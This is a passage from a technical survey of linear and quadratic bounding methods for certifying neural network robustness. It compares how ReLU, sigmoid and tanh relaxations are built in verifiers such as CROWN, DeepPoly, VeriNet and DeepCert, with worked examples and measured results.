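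For the absolute value |y|, the lower line ay is sound for any a between −1 and 1. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, pair it with a horizontal upper line at the larger of |l| and u. Their formula, as printed, has l where it needs −l, which would be unsound when |l| > u. The secant is tighter than the horizontal line. For l = −1 and u = 2, it rises from 1 to 2, while the horizontal line stays at 2. The area between the lower line and the curve is (1 + a)l²/2 + (1 − a)u²/2, so comparing u with |l| again determines whether to use a slope of 1 or −1.

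### What the adaptive slope gained in 2018

Zhang and colleagues tested the adaptive slope against Fast-Lin on the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They reused the trained networks from Weng and colleagues' study, along with the same 100 random test images and randomly chosen rival classes. They skipped images that the network misclassified and averaged the certified radii over the rest.

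On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the adaptive slope increased the average certified radius by 19% for l₁ perturbations and by 21% for l₂ and l∞. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of the same width, the increase was 26% in all three norms. Computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as with Fast-Lin, although the paper says the increase was less than a factor of two. The time per image rose from 1.5–1.8 seconds to 3.5–3.8 on the MNIST network, and from 9–13 seconds to 17–22 on the CIFAR-10 network.

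The results for l∞ perturbations also show how far the certificates were from the best attacks:

| Network (layers × neurons) | Fast-Lin radius | Adaptive radius | Gain | Average size of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 25% | 0.024 |
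| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 0.022 |

The gain grows with depth, probably because tighter lines in one layer narrow the intervals in the next, which tightens the lines there too. The trend is clearest among the three MNIST networks, because the other, deeper networks also classify different images. But the certificates become weaker with depth. The attacks were about four times as large as the certified radius for two layers and 13 times as large for four. The true radius lies between the certified radius and the attack size, so a gain of 21% may close only a small part of the gap.

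Zhang and colleagues also tested networks small enough for Reluplex to compute the exact radius. The adaptive slope again did better than Fast-Lin, but by less than on the large networks. Earlier measurements by Weng and colleagues suggest why. On a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the exact l∞ radius averaged 0.078 and Fast-Lin certified 0.031. A linear programming solver that kept both lower lines for every neuron certified only 0.032, and no choice of a single slope per neuron can exceed that. For l₂, the solver's radius was 46% larger than Fast-Lin's, so better slopes could help more.

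### When the smaller area gives the worse bound

A smaller area doesn't always lead to a better bound, despite the average gains. In the two-neuron network, the adaptive slope for z₁ is 1, which loses an area of 1.125, compared with 1.875 for the parallel slope. Yet the adaptive slope gives a looser lower bound on the output, −2.5 instead of −1.9375.

The adaptive line is exact at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where the output is lowest, but not at another corner, x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the true output is 0. There z₁ is −1.5, so ReLU(z₁) is 0, but the adaptive line gives −1.5. The upper line for ReLU(z₂) adds another error of 1, which lowers the linear function to −2.5. The area measures the error across the whole interval, but the bound depends only on the input where the final linear function is lowest.

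Where that input is depends on the later layers. Suppose the output is ReLU(z₁) − w·ReLU(z₂), with w between 0 and 2. Inserting the lines gives

(a − w/2)x₁ + (a + w/2)x₂ + a/2 − w,

and the slope that makes its minimum as high as possible is a = w/2. At this value the two x₁ terms cancel. The interval for z₁ is the same throughout, but the best slope runs from 0 to 1:

| w | Best slope | Bound with the best slope | Bound with the adaptive slope (1) | Bound with the parallel slope (0.625) |
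|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.75 | −2.5 | −1.94 |
| 2 | 1 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.69 |

No formula that uses only l and u can give the best slope in all three rows, because l and u are the same in each. The formula would also have to use the weight w and the slope of the line around the other neuron. In a deep network, this information is spread over all the later layers, and it differs for each output that the algorithm bounds.

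One safeguard is to run interval arithmetic alongside the lines, which adds little computation because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher do this at every layer and keep the tighter of the two limits on each neuron. In the middle row of the table, this would raise the adaptive bound from −2.5 to −2. They find that neither method is always better, but interval arithmetic tends to do better on networks that are very narrow or have few layers.

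DeepPoly, which uses the fixed rule, is still among the most widely used certifiers of its kind, according to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025). Newer verifiers can adjust the slope a by gradient ascent on the output bound, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats DeepPoly's choice of 0 or 1 as the special case of this search with no adjustment steps.

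## Sigmoid and tanh units: secants, midpoint tangents and endpoint tangents

Sigmoid, tanh and arctan are curved, unlike ReLU, so their linear bounds add some error on every interval. Both the upper and lower bounds now involve a choice.

The examples use the sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at y = 0. Its slope, σ′(y) = σ(y)(1 − σ(y)), reaches its maximum of 0.25 at y = 0 and decreases on both sides. The results also apply to tanh, because tanh(y) = 2σ(2y) − 1. To bound tanh on [l, u], a program can bound the sigmoid on [2l, 2u] and rescale the lines.

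### Intervals on one side of zero

If l is zero or more, the sigmoid is concave on the whole interval. The secant is then the best lower line, for the same reason it is the best upper line for ReLU. Every tangent is a valid upper line. If u is zero or less, the sigmoid is convex, so the secant is the best upper line and every tangent is a valid lower line.

This leaves the choice of tangent. Zhang and colleagues leave it open, and CROWN's rules accept a tangent at any point d between l and u. (Their running text mixes up the convex and concave cases here, but their tables are correct.) The choice makes a large difference on the interval from 0 to 2:

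| Line | Height at y = 1 | Area between line and curve |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 0 | 0.750 | 0.066 |
| Tangent at 1, the midpoint | 0.731 | 0.028 |
| Tangent at 2 | 0.776 | 0.118 |
| Secant, below the curve | 0.690 | 0.053 |

The midpoint has become the standard point of tangency. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, describe it as part of CROWN's procedure. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also pairs the midpoint tangent with the secant for tanh.

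Halving the interval's width, to run from 0.5 to 1.5, reduces the area between the curve and the midpoint tangent to 0.0037 and the area between the curve and the secant to 0.0073, each less than a seventh of its previous value. For short intervals, each area is roughly proportional to the cube of the width, and the secant's area is about twice the midpoint tangent's.

### Why the midpoint is best

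The area under a straight line over [l, u] is the width, u − l, times the line's height at the midpoint, m = (l + u)/2, because the line is as far above that height on one side of m as it is below it on the other. The area under the curve is fixed, so the upper line with the smallest error is the one that is lowest at m.

A valid upper line can't be below σ(m) at m. The midpoint tangent equals σ(m) there, so no valid upper line leaves a smaller area. On a convex interval, the same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the midpoint tangent is the best lower line.

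In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) prove the result this way for tangents to a strictly concave function. A year earlier, Henriksen and Lomuscio had derived it by calculus for their verifier VeriNet. They write the area as a function of the touching point, set its derivative to zero and obtain (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)), which simplifies to the midpoint (u + l)/2.

The tangent at t has height σ(t) + σ′(t)(m − t) at the midpoint m. The derivative of this height with respect to t is σ″(t)(m − t), and σ″ is negative on a concave stretch. The height therefore falls until t reaches m and rises afterwards, so moving the touching point away from the midpoint in either direction makes the area larger.

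Backward substitution requires one line above the curve and one below, although several lines on each side would fit better. OVERT, which verifies systems controlled by a neural network, divides each curved stretch into pieces and uses a separate tangent or secant for each. The resulting bound has kinks, so Sidrane and colleagues need a mixed-integer solver to reason about it.

### Crossing intervals and VeriNet's three cases

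On a crossing interval, neither the secant nor the midpoint tangent is sure to stay on one side of the curve. Henriksen and Lomuscio give a rule for the upper line that tries three candidates in order:

1. Use the secant if it stays above the curve.
2. Otherwise, use the midpoint tangent if it stays above the curve.
3. Otherwise, use the endpoint tangent, which passes through the curve at l and touches it at some positive point d.

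Each validity check needs only one comparison. The secant is valid exactly when its slope is at most σ′(u), because if the curve rises above the secant anywhere, it does so next to u, where it must approach the shared endpoint with a smaller slope than the secant. A tangent at a positive point always lies above the concave half of the curve. On the convex half, the curve can rise above the tangent only if it does so at l, so it is enough to compare their heights there. If the midpoint is negative, its tangent lies below the curve at l and fails the same check.

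The three cases look like this for the sigmoid:

| Interval | Slope of secant, and σ′(u) | Midpoint tangent at l, and σ(l) | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 1 | 0.143, 0.197 | not needed | Secant |
| −1 to 2 | 0.204, 0.105 | 0.2700, 0.2689 | Midpoint tangent |
| −2 to 3 | 0.167, 0.045 | 0.035, 0.119 | Endpoint tangent |

On the interval from −1 to 2, the midpoint tangent is only 0.001 above the sigmoid at the left end. On the interval from −2 to 3, it is 0.084 below the sigmoid at the left end, so it is not a valid upper bound. The endpoint tangent for the second interval touches the curve at about 0.92 and has slope 0.204.

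By the area argument, the best upper line is the valid one with the lowest height at the midpoint m, and each choice meets this criterion. Every valid line is at or above the curve at l and u, so at m it is at least as high as the secant. The secant is therefore best when it is valid. If the midpoint tangent is valid, it is best because it touches the curve at m, and no valid line can be below the curve there. If neither is valid, m lies between l and the touching point d. The endpoint tangent meets the curve at l and d, and every valid line is at or above the curve at both points, so no valid line can be lower at m.

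For the lower line, the program applies the same rule to the mirrored interval, from −u to −l, and reflects the resulting line back. A neuron's two lines can come from different cases. For example, on the interval from −1 to 2, the upper line is the midpoint tangent, while the lower line is an endpoint tangent that passes through the curve at 2 and touches it at about −0.92.

For crossing intervals, CROWN uses the endpoint tangent, or the secant if the touching point would lie beyond the end of the interval. It does not use the midpoint tangent, even when that would be tighter. On the interval from −1 to 4, CROWN's upper line touches the curve at y = 0.49 and reaches 1.45 at the right end, although the sigmoid never exceeds 1. The area between this line and the curve is 0.59. The midpoint tangent, at y = 1.5, is also a valid upper bound and reduces the area to 0.38.

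If the first attempt at a proof fails, VeriNet can split a neuron's interval at the input where the sigmoid is halfway between σ(l) and σ(u). For the interval from −2 to 3, this input is 0.14, and splitting there reduces the total area between the best bounding lines from 0.53 to 0.33. Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its error completely, which is why VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks. Each piece of a split sigmoid is still curved, so the method is sound but not complete for S-shaped functions.

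### Finding the touching point

The endpoint tangent touches the curve where the slope of the curve equals the slope of the line back to the left endpoint:

σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l).

No formula gives d directly, but Zhong and colleagues prove that each negative l has exactly one positive solution. They show this by considering the secant from l to t as t increases. The secant's slope increases until t reaches d and decreases afterwards, so the endpoint tangent is the steepest of these secants.

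On the interval from −2 to 3, CROWN's binary search for d can start with the range from 0 to 3. It then takes 15 halvings to narrow this range to a width of less than 0.0001.

VeriNet's method needs far fewer steps. It starts with the secant from l to u and finds the positive point where the curve has the same slope. It then takes the secant from l to that point, finds the next matching point, and so on. For the sigmoid, the point with slope s has a closed formula,

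σ(z) = (1 + √(1 − 4s))/2,

and a logarithm converts σ(z) back to z. Starting from 3, the steps give 1.317, 0.942 and 0.9167, while the exact value is 0.9166. The error falls from 0.4 to 0.025 to 0.0001, roughly squaring (up to a constant factor) each time. This happens because the secant's slope is at its peak at d, so a small error in the point hardly changes the slope used in the next step.

Henriksen and Lomuscio also prove that every intermediate point is greater than d and closer to d than the one before. The tangents at these points are all valid, so the program can stop after any fixed number of steps without losing soundness, which makes the rule strictly constant-time.

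The touching point d of the upper line depends only on l, so the program can also compute d in advance for a grid of values of l and store the results in a lookup table. As l becomes more negative, d increases, and a tangent at a point beyond d is still valid. The safe choice is therefore the table entry for the next grid value below l. With a grid spacing of 0.01, this adds less than 0.001 to the area on the interval from −2 to 3.

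### Rules that avoid the search

DeepZ and DeepPoly use only the slopes at the two endpoints. DeepZ, introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses the smaller of σ′(l) and σ′(u) as the slope of both lines. The upper line meets the curve at u and the lower line meets it at l.

These lines are sound because the slope of an S-shaped function increases until the input reaches zero and decreases afterwards, so it is smallest on any interval at one of the endpoints. The curve is therefore at least as steep as both lines throughout the interval. Moving left from u, the curve drops at least as fast as the upper line and so stays below it. Moving right from l, the curve climbs at least as fast as the lower line and so stays above it.

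DeepPoly, from Singh and colleagues, uses the same lines on intervals that cross zero. On intervals to one side of zero, it replaces one of them with the secant, which is the lower line for positive inputs and the upper line for negative ones. The other line is the tangent at the endpoint where the curve is flatter. On short intervals, this tangent leaves about four times as much area between itself and the curve as the midpoint tangent does. The ratio is similar in the table for the interval from 0 to 2 (0.118 against 0.028).

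On wide intervals that cross zero, a line with the smaller endpoint slope is far too flat. For the sigmoid on [−2, 3], that slope is 0.045, while the curve's average slope is 0.167.

A better closed formula gives both lines the slope of the secant, k. When the curve crosses the secant, as it does between −2 and 3, it has slope k at two points inside the interval, one on each side of zero. The tangent at the positive point is a valid upper line, and the tangent at the negative point is a valid lower line. This is because the curve minus ky has the same value at l and u, and between them it falls to its minimum at the negative point, rises to its maximum at the positive point and then falls again. The sigmoid's formula for the point with a given slope gives both points, here ±1.317. VeriNet's iteration gives the same upper line after one step.

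DeepCert uses this slope on other intervals. It is the verifier of Wu and Zhang, in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*, and its rule compares k with the slopes at the two ends:

- If σ′(l) > k > σ′(u), the secant is a valid lower line, and the upper line is the tangent parallel to it.
- If σ′(l) < k < σ′(u), the secant is a valid upper line, and the lower line is the tangent parallel to it.
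- If both endpoint slopes are smaller than k, the curve crosses the secant, and both lines are endpoint tangents.

The endpoint slopes can't both be larger than k. Wu and Zhang describe the rule as constant-time. This is clear for parallel tangents, but endpoint tangents also require finding a touching point, so the rule is constant-time only if the program finds that point in a fixed number of steps.

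The parallel tangent leaves almost as little area above the curve as the midpoint tangent. On the interval from 0 to 2, it touches the curve at 1.07 and leaves an area of 0.0288, compared with 0.0283 for the midpoint tangent. Its greatest vertical distance from the lower line, the secant, is smaller, at 0.041 compared with 0.047. No upper line can make this distance smaller, because every valid upper line must lie on or above the curve at the point where the curve is farthest from the secant. The parallel tangent would therefore suit a method like VeriNet's, which records only the largest gap between a neuron's lines.

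*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* uses a midpoint tangent for tanh and also bounds the derivative of tanh. A control barrier function shows that a controlled system stays within a safe region, and checking one requires bounds on the network's derivative as well as its output. The derivative of tanh is concave between about −0.66 and 0.66 and convex outside. Where it is convex, the method bounds it between a secant and the tangent parallel to that secant.

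The following table gives the area between the upper and lower lines for the sigmoid on two crossing intervals:

| Rule | −2 to 3 | −1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic (horizontal lines) | 4.17 | 3.57 |
| DeepZ and DeepPoly | 3.04 | 3.12 |
| Two lines with the secant's slope | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| CROWN | 0.53 | 1.16 |
| DeepCert | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| VeriNet | 0.53 | 0.96 |

VeriNet's rule has the smallest area by design, and DeepCert's is only 0.001 larger on the second interval. Two lines with the secant's slope give an area only slightly larger than the best rules do, and they need no search. DeepPoly's area is almost six times VeriNet's on the first interval. Henriksen and Lomuscio consider their tighter lines the most likely reason VeriNet proved more cases than DeepPoly on sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, although a smaller area doesn't always give a better bound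 on the network.

### Rounding errors

A computed touching point is only approximate. This is harmless on an interval to one side of zero, because the tangent at a slightly different point is still a valid bound. With an endpoint tangent, an error in the wrong direction makes the line cross the curve, and which direction is safe depends on how the program builds the line.

When l = −2, the exact touching point is 0.9166. A program can draw the tangent to the curve at the point it computes. If that point is 0.93, the line's height at y = −2 is 0.123, which is above the curve's 0.119. If it is 0.90, the height is only 0.115, so the line is below the curve and the bound is unsound. Any error in the computed point must therefore be to the right of the exact point, and VeriNet's iteration stays on that side.

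CROWN's formula instead takes the curve's slope at the computed point and draws a line with that slope through the left endpoint. The computed point must now fall on the opposite side of the exact tangent point to be safe, because the line must be at least as steep as the exact tangent. The line is valid if the computed point is 0.90, where the slope is 0.2055, but invalid if it is 0.93, where the slope is 0.2029 and the line passes 0.003 below the curve near 0.92.

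A third construction draws the secant from the left endpoint to the computed point, as in the formula Zhong and colleagues give for CROWN. The exact endpoint tangent is the steepest such secant, so an error in the computed point in either direction makes the line too flat. The line is then not strictly a bound, but the violation is tiny because the secant's slope barely changes near its maximum.

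Even with the point on the safe side, rounding errors in σ, the slope and the intercept can make a bound unsound. OVERT moves every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small margin, which is sound if the margin is larger than all the rounding errors combined. A more thorough approach is to round each operation in the safe direction. DeepPoly combines its floating-point lines with intervals to account for rounding, and Singh and colleagues state that DeepZ is also sound for floating-point arithmetic. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that VeriNet is not, but wrote in 2020 that they knew of no case where this had caused a problem in robustness verification.

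PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, lets a network's owner prove that the network is robust without revealing its weights, using a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof. Searching for the touching point inside such a proof would take a lot of computation, so PANDA searches outside it and proves only that the resulting line is valid.

This check needs only the endpoints l and u and the points where the curve has the same slope as the line. An S-shaped function has any given positive slope at no more than two points, so there are at most four points to check. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest at one of them, so a line on the correct side of the curve at all of them is on the correct side throughout the interval. An ordinary verifier could run the same test after finding each line, with a fixed amount of computation per neuron.

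However, PANDA's own arithmetic is coarser than floating point. It rounds numbers to 14 bits in most experiments. On networks with four layers of 1,024 neurons, its results differed from CROWN's by 2.5% for sigmoid and 6.3% for tanh, but by only 0.01% for ReLU. PANDA still certified every case that CROWN had certified. The proof covers the rounded calculation, but applying its result to the original network relies on tests and a heuristic assumption.

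Slopes close to zero, which occur where the sigmoid is almost flat, need special handling. CROWN writes a line as α(y + β), where α is the slope, so computing β involves dividing by α. At y = 40, double-precision arithmetic rounds the sigmoid to exactly 1 and its computed slope to 0, and the division fails. Zhang and colleagues recommend calculating the intercept, αβ, directly as σ(d) − αd.

The other is an interval so narrow that l and u nearly coincide, which makes the secant's slope a quotient of two tiny differences. Suppose l is 1, and u is greater by about a millionth, which is eight steps of single-precision arithmetic. The rounded values of σ then differ by three or four of their own steps, and the computed slope is 0.1875 or 0.25 instead of 0.197. If l equals u, the quotient is 0/0. (VeriNet's original formula for the midpoint has the same defect, which (l + u)/2 avoids.)

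If l = u, Zhong and colleagues use the tangent at that point as both bounds. If the interval is very narrow, a program can use either DeepZ's lines, whose slope comes from the derivative and needs no division by u − l, or horizontal lines at σ(l) and σ(u). On an interval of width 10⁻⁶, the horizontal lines are at most 0.25 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so the loss is negligible.

### Measured results for CROWN

Zhang and colleagues compared the four activation functions on separately trained networks, choosing training settings that gave similar accuracy. For l∞ perturbations, the average certified radius and time per image were:

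| Network (layers × neurons) | Measure | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | Radius | 0.0258 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |
| | Seconds | 1.37 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | Radius | 0.00114 | 0.00055 | – | 0.00055 |
| | Seconds | 49.3 | 59.7 | – | 58.0 |

They left out sigmoid on CIFAR-10 because those networks were much less accurate than the others.

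The paper reports about 20% additional time for S-shaped functions. This fits the CIFAR-10 networks, where the increase ranged from 16% to 25% over the three norms, but on the smaller MNIST networks it was 28% to 40%. As networks get wider, the time for the matrix products in backward substitution grows much faster than the number of touching points, so computing the lines should take a smaller share of the time in large networks.

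The tanh and arctan networks have about half the certified radius of the ReLU networks for l∞ perturbations. The differences are smaller for l₁ perturbations on MNIST, with radii of 3.00 for ReLU, 2.94 for sigmoid, 2.48 for tanh and 2.33 for arctan. These figures don't show whether the bounding lines are looser for S-shaped functions or the networks are less robust, because each activation function was used in a different network and the exact radii are unknown.

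### What DeepCert's gains were measured against

Wu and Zhang report that DeepCert increased the certified radius by up to 286.3% and ran up to 1,566.8 times as fast as other tools. These two figures come from different comparisons:

| Reported gain | Compared with | Network and norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 286.3% larger | CROWN | 8 layers, tanh, l₁ | 0.048 to 0.185 |
| 1,566.8 times as fast | FROWN | 4 layers, sigmoid, l₁ | 2,052.5 to 1.3 seconds |
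| Radius 76.6% larger | CNN-Cert | 5 residual blocks, tanh, l₁ | 0.037 to 0.065 |

FROWN is the version of CROWN that Lyu and colleagues built to search for better lines by gradient descent. Its slowness is the price of that search, so the speedup says little about other closed-form rules. Against CROWN, DeepCert was often slower. In the test with the 286.3% gain, it took 16.9 seconds and CROWN took 4.0. (The paper's introduction mentions a speedup of up to 3.7 times over CROWN, but the largest in its results is 1.9.)

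The comparison with CNN-Cert, a CROWN-style verifier for convolutional networks, is the most informative because DeepCert extends CNN-Cert by changing only the lines that bound each neuron. Wu and Zhang tested both on 21 networks in three norms, averaging the radius over 100 images. DeepCert's radius was larger in all 63 comparisons, with a median gain of 12% and almost no difference in running time. The gains were below 3% on LeNet-5, a small classic image classifier, and between 12% and 77% on residual networks, in which later layers reuse the outputs of earlier ones.

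These results also cast doubt on the 286.3%. On the same 8-layer tanh network, CNN-Cert certified an average l₁ radius of 0.176 and DeepCert 0.190. CROWN certified 0.048 in a separate test with 10 images, for which Wu and Zhang had converted the convolutional network into a fully connected one. If replacing CNN-Cert's lines with parallel tangents gained only 8%, most of the nearly fourfold difference between DeepCert and CROWN probably has another cause, such as the conversion or the CROWN program they used.

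DeepCert did not always give the largest radius. On the 8-layer sigmoid network, FROWN's search certified larger radii in all three norms. DeepCert's radii were 11% smaller for l∞ and less than 1% smaller for l₁. FROWN took about an hour and a half per image.

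## Taylor expansions with a bounded remainder

The midpoint tangent also follows from the more general idea of approximating the activation function near a point and bounding the error. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function by its tangent at that point, and the remainder is the difference between the two. *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming* (Lin, Yang et al., 2019) used this expansion to verify sigmoid networks with a tool called RobustVerifier.

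### A tangent shifted up and down

The method expands the sigmoid at the midpoint m = (l + u)/2, which gives the tangent

p(y) = σ(m) + σ′(m)(y − m).

It then finds an interval that contains the remainder σ(y) − p(y) for every y in [l, u]. Adding the lower end of this interval to p gives a line below the curve, and adding the upper end gives a parallel line above it.

On the interval from 0 to 2, the tangent to the sigmoid at the midpoint y = 1 is 0.034 above the curve at the left end and 0.0469 above it at the right end, so the exact range of the remainder is [−0.0469, 0]. The upper line is therefore the tangent itself, and the lower line is the tangent moved down by 0.0469.

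The upper line is the midpoint tangent whenever that tangent is a valid upper bound, as it is on every concave interval, and it is then the best upper line by area. The lower line is looser than the secant because it must have the same slope as the tangent. It meets the curve at y = 2 but is 0.012 below it at y = 0, while the secant meets the curve at both ends. The parallel lines enclose an area of 0.094, compared with 0.081 for the midpoint tangent and the secant. On a convex interval, the lower line is the midpoint tangent and the upper line is looser than the secant.

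The results vary on crossing intervals. Between −2 and 3, the remainder runs from −0.257 to 0.084, and the parallel lines enclose an area of 1.71, compared with 0.53 for VeriNet's lines and 0.69 for two lines with the secant's slope. Between −1 and 4, the midpoint tangent is a valid upper line and the area is 1.04, smaller than CROWN's 1.16 and close to VeriNet's 0.96.

Finding the exact range of the remainder takes constant time. The remainder can only reach its extremes at l, at u, or where the sigmoid has the same slope as the tangent, which happens only at m and −m. It is therefore enough to evaluate the remainder at these points, leaving out −m if it is outside the interval.

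Lin and colleagues write only that they enclose the remainder by interval evaluation, without giving the formula they evaluate. The choice matters a great deal. If a program computes separate ranges for the sigmoid and the tangent and subtracts them, the dependency problem returns and the lines are useless:

| Enclosure of the sigmoid on [0, 2] | Remainder interval | Area between the lines |
|---|---|---|
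| Midpoint tangent and secant | – | 0.081 |
| Parallel lines, exact remainder | [−0.0469, 0] | 0.094 |
| Parallel lines, Lagrange bound using the sign of σ″ | [−0.0481, 0] | 0.096 |
| Parallel lines, symmetric Lagrange bound | [−0.0481, 0.0481] | 0.192 |
| Horizontal lines | – | 0.76 |
| Parallel lines, ranges subtracted | [−0.428, 0.346] | 1.55 |

### The Lagrange bound and how it scales

The Lagrange bound needs only a limit on the second derivative. Taylor's theorem states that the remainder at y equals σ″(ξ)(y − m)²/2 for some point ξ between m and y. The distance from y to m is at most (u − l)/2. If M is the largest absolute value of σ″ on the interval, the remainder's absolute value is therefore at most

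M(u − l)²/8.

For the sigmoid, |σ″| has its maximum of 0.0962 at y = ±1.317. The interval from 0 to 2 contains one of these points, so the remainder bound is 0.0962 × 4/8 = 0.0481, slightly more than the true value of 0.0469. The remainder is never positive on this interval because σ″ is never positive there, but the symmetric version still moves the upper line up by 0.0481, which doubles the area between the lines. A program can avoid this by checking the sign of σ″.

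Because of the square in the formula, halving the interval quarters the error. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the exact remainder reaches −0.0118, about a quarter of −0.0469. The area falls to an eighth, since the interval is also half as wide. With horizontal lines, halving a short interval only halves the gap. A verifier that splits intervals to reduce the gap a hundredfold therefore needs pieces a tenth as wide with Taylor lines and a hundredth as wide with horizontal ones.

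ReLU does not have this benefit at its kink, where it has no second derivative. The gap between Fast-Lin's lines is 0.5 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 0.25 on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, so the error around zero shrinks only in proportion to the interval's width.

The Lagrange bound grows with the square of the interval's width, so it becomes loose on wide intervals. Between −10 and 10 it is 4.8, although the sigmoid varies by less than 1. Horizontal lines at σ(l) and σ(u) are far tighter there.

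### From the lines to a certificate

RobustVerifier also keeps those horizontal lines, so each neuron has four linear constraints. On the interval from −2 to 3, adding the lines reduces the enclosed area from 1.71 to 1.21. The tool computes pre-activation intervals with interval arithmetic and passes all the constraints to a linear programming solver. If the lowest margin the solver finds is not positive, the tool runs the real network on the solver's worst input to check whether it is a counterexample. If it isn't, the result is inconclusive.

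The linear program has an error as printed. Lin and colleagues need the smallest margin over all inputs and all rival classes, but their program maximises a number t that every margin must reach or exceed. Since the solver also chooses the input, it would find the most favourable input instead of the worst one. The original image always gives a positive t, so every region would count as robust. The reported success rates are well below 100%, so their code presumably solved a different problem. The correct form minimises the margin separately for each rival class.

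The same parallel lines also work in backward substitution, which needs only a slope and an intercept for each line. Both lines have slope σ′(m), and their intercepts are σ(m) − σ′(m)m plus the lower or upper end of the remainder interval. As in Fast-Lin, one chain of matrix products gives both output bounds because the lines share a slope. This version replaces the solver with a single pass for each bound and can use CROWN's tighter intervals, but it must drop the horizontal lines or choose between them and the tangents. Testing the lines in this setting therefore does not test the original tool.

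Lin and colleagues ran their experiments before CROWN-style comparisons became standard. They changed a 5 × 5 block of pixels in the top left corner of MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each, and measured the share of images for which a tool found a proof or a counterexample. With changes of up to 0.1, RobustVerifier decided 95.9% of cases and interval arithmetic alone decided 92.6%. With changes of up to 0.3, the figures were 70.6% and 65.3%. The difference was greater in deeper networks. At a change of 0.2, RobustVerifier decided 87.9% of cases with five layers and 34.7% with ten, while interval arithmetic decided 83.9% and 14.2%. RobustVerifier's lines depend on the intervals from interval arithmetic, which widen with each layer, and this probably explains much of RobustVerifier's decline.

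The tool also decided more than 82% of cases on networks for Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. Lin and colleagues describe these networks as having at least 180,000 neurons, but a 300 × 200 colour image has 180,000 input values, and each hidden layer had only 40 to 150 neurons. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can handle large inputs than that it can handle many sigmoids.

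### Quadratic bounds on a neuron

Parabolas can also bound the activation, and they can follow a curve more closely than lines can. Zhang and colleagues included this option in CROWN as CROWN-Quad, which adds a term ηy² to each line.

For a crossing ReLU, one possible lower bound is the parabola y(y − l)/(u − l), which meets the ReLU at l, at 0 and at u. The area between the parabola and the ReLU is (u² + ul + l²)/6. For l = −1 and u = 1, this is 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the best straight line. The parabola leaves a smaller area than the adaptive slope unless the interval extends more than twice as far on one side of zero as on the other.

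In the two-neuron network, z₁ runs from −1.5 to 2.5, so the parabola is z₁(z₁ + 1.5)/4. Together with the usual upper line for ReLU(z₂), it gives

y ≥ z₁(z₁ + 1.5)/4 − 0.5(z₂ + 2).

The minimum of the right-hand side over the input square is −1.766, at x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = −1. The adaptive slope gives −2.5, the parallel slope −1.94 and the best possible slope −1.75. So the parabola gives nearly the same bound as the best line, and choosing it doesn't require the later weights.

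That minimum is hard to find. With parabolas on both sides, the output bound becomes a quadratic function of the inputs, and each neuron contributes its η times its coefficient. Coefficients have both signs, so the function generally bends upwards in some directions and downwards in others, which makes minimising it a non-convex problem. Gradient descent may stop at a local minimum, and the value there is not a sound lower bound because the function could be lower elsewhere.

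Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using parabolas on only one side. For a lower bound on the output, neurons with positive coefficients get an upward-bending parabola below the curve, and neurons with negative coefficients get a straight line above it, as in the example. Every quadratic term then bends upwards, so the problem is convex. They solve it by projected gradient descent, which takes a step downhill and moves back into the ball if the step has left it. They report that a few iterations are usually enough.

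Gradient descent approaches the minimum from above, so the value at which it stops is slightly too high to be a guaranteed lower bound. The tangent plane at the last point can provide one, because a convex function never goes below its tangent planes. The dual-norm formula gives the plane's exact minimum over the ball, and this minimum is the bound.

Network depth is a more serious limitation. With one hidden layer, the quadratic bound is a function of the inputs, and the program can minimise it directly. In a deeper network, the bound contains products of pairs of neurons' outputs, and backward substitution has no simple way to replace them. Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping at that layer and using the numerical limits on its outputs, which discards how those outputs depend on earlier layers. They report results for CROWN-Quad only on small two-layer ReLU networks, where it and the adaptive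 slope certified the largest radii among the fast methods. Because the quadratic bound is minimised iteratively, the method also has no closed formula, unlike with linear bounds.

### Expanding the whole network

The methods so far expand one neuron at a time and then combine the results. One can also expand a whole smooth network at the centre of the input region. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) does this to first order. The gradient (the output's slopes with respect to each input) replaces σ′, and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) replaces σ″.

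Let f be the output, x₀ the centre of an l₂ ball of radius ε, and γ a proven limit on the size of the Hessian anywhere in the ball. Then

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + ε‖∇f(x₀)‖₂ + γε²/2.

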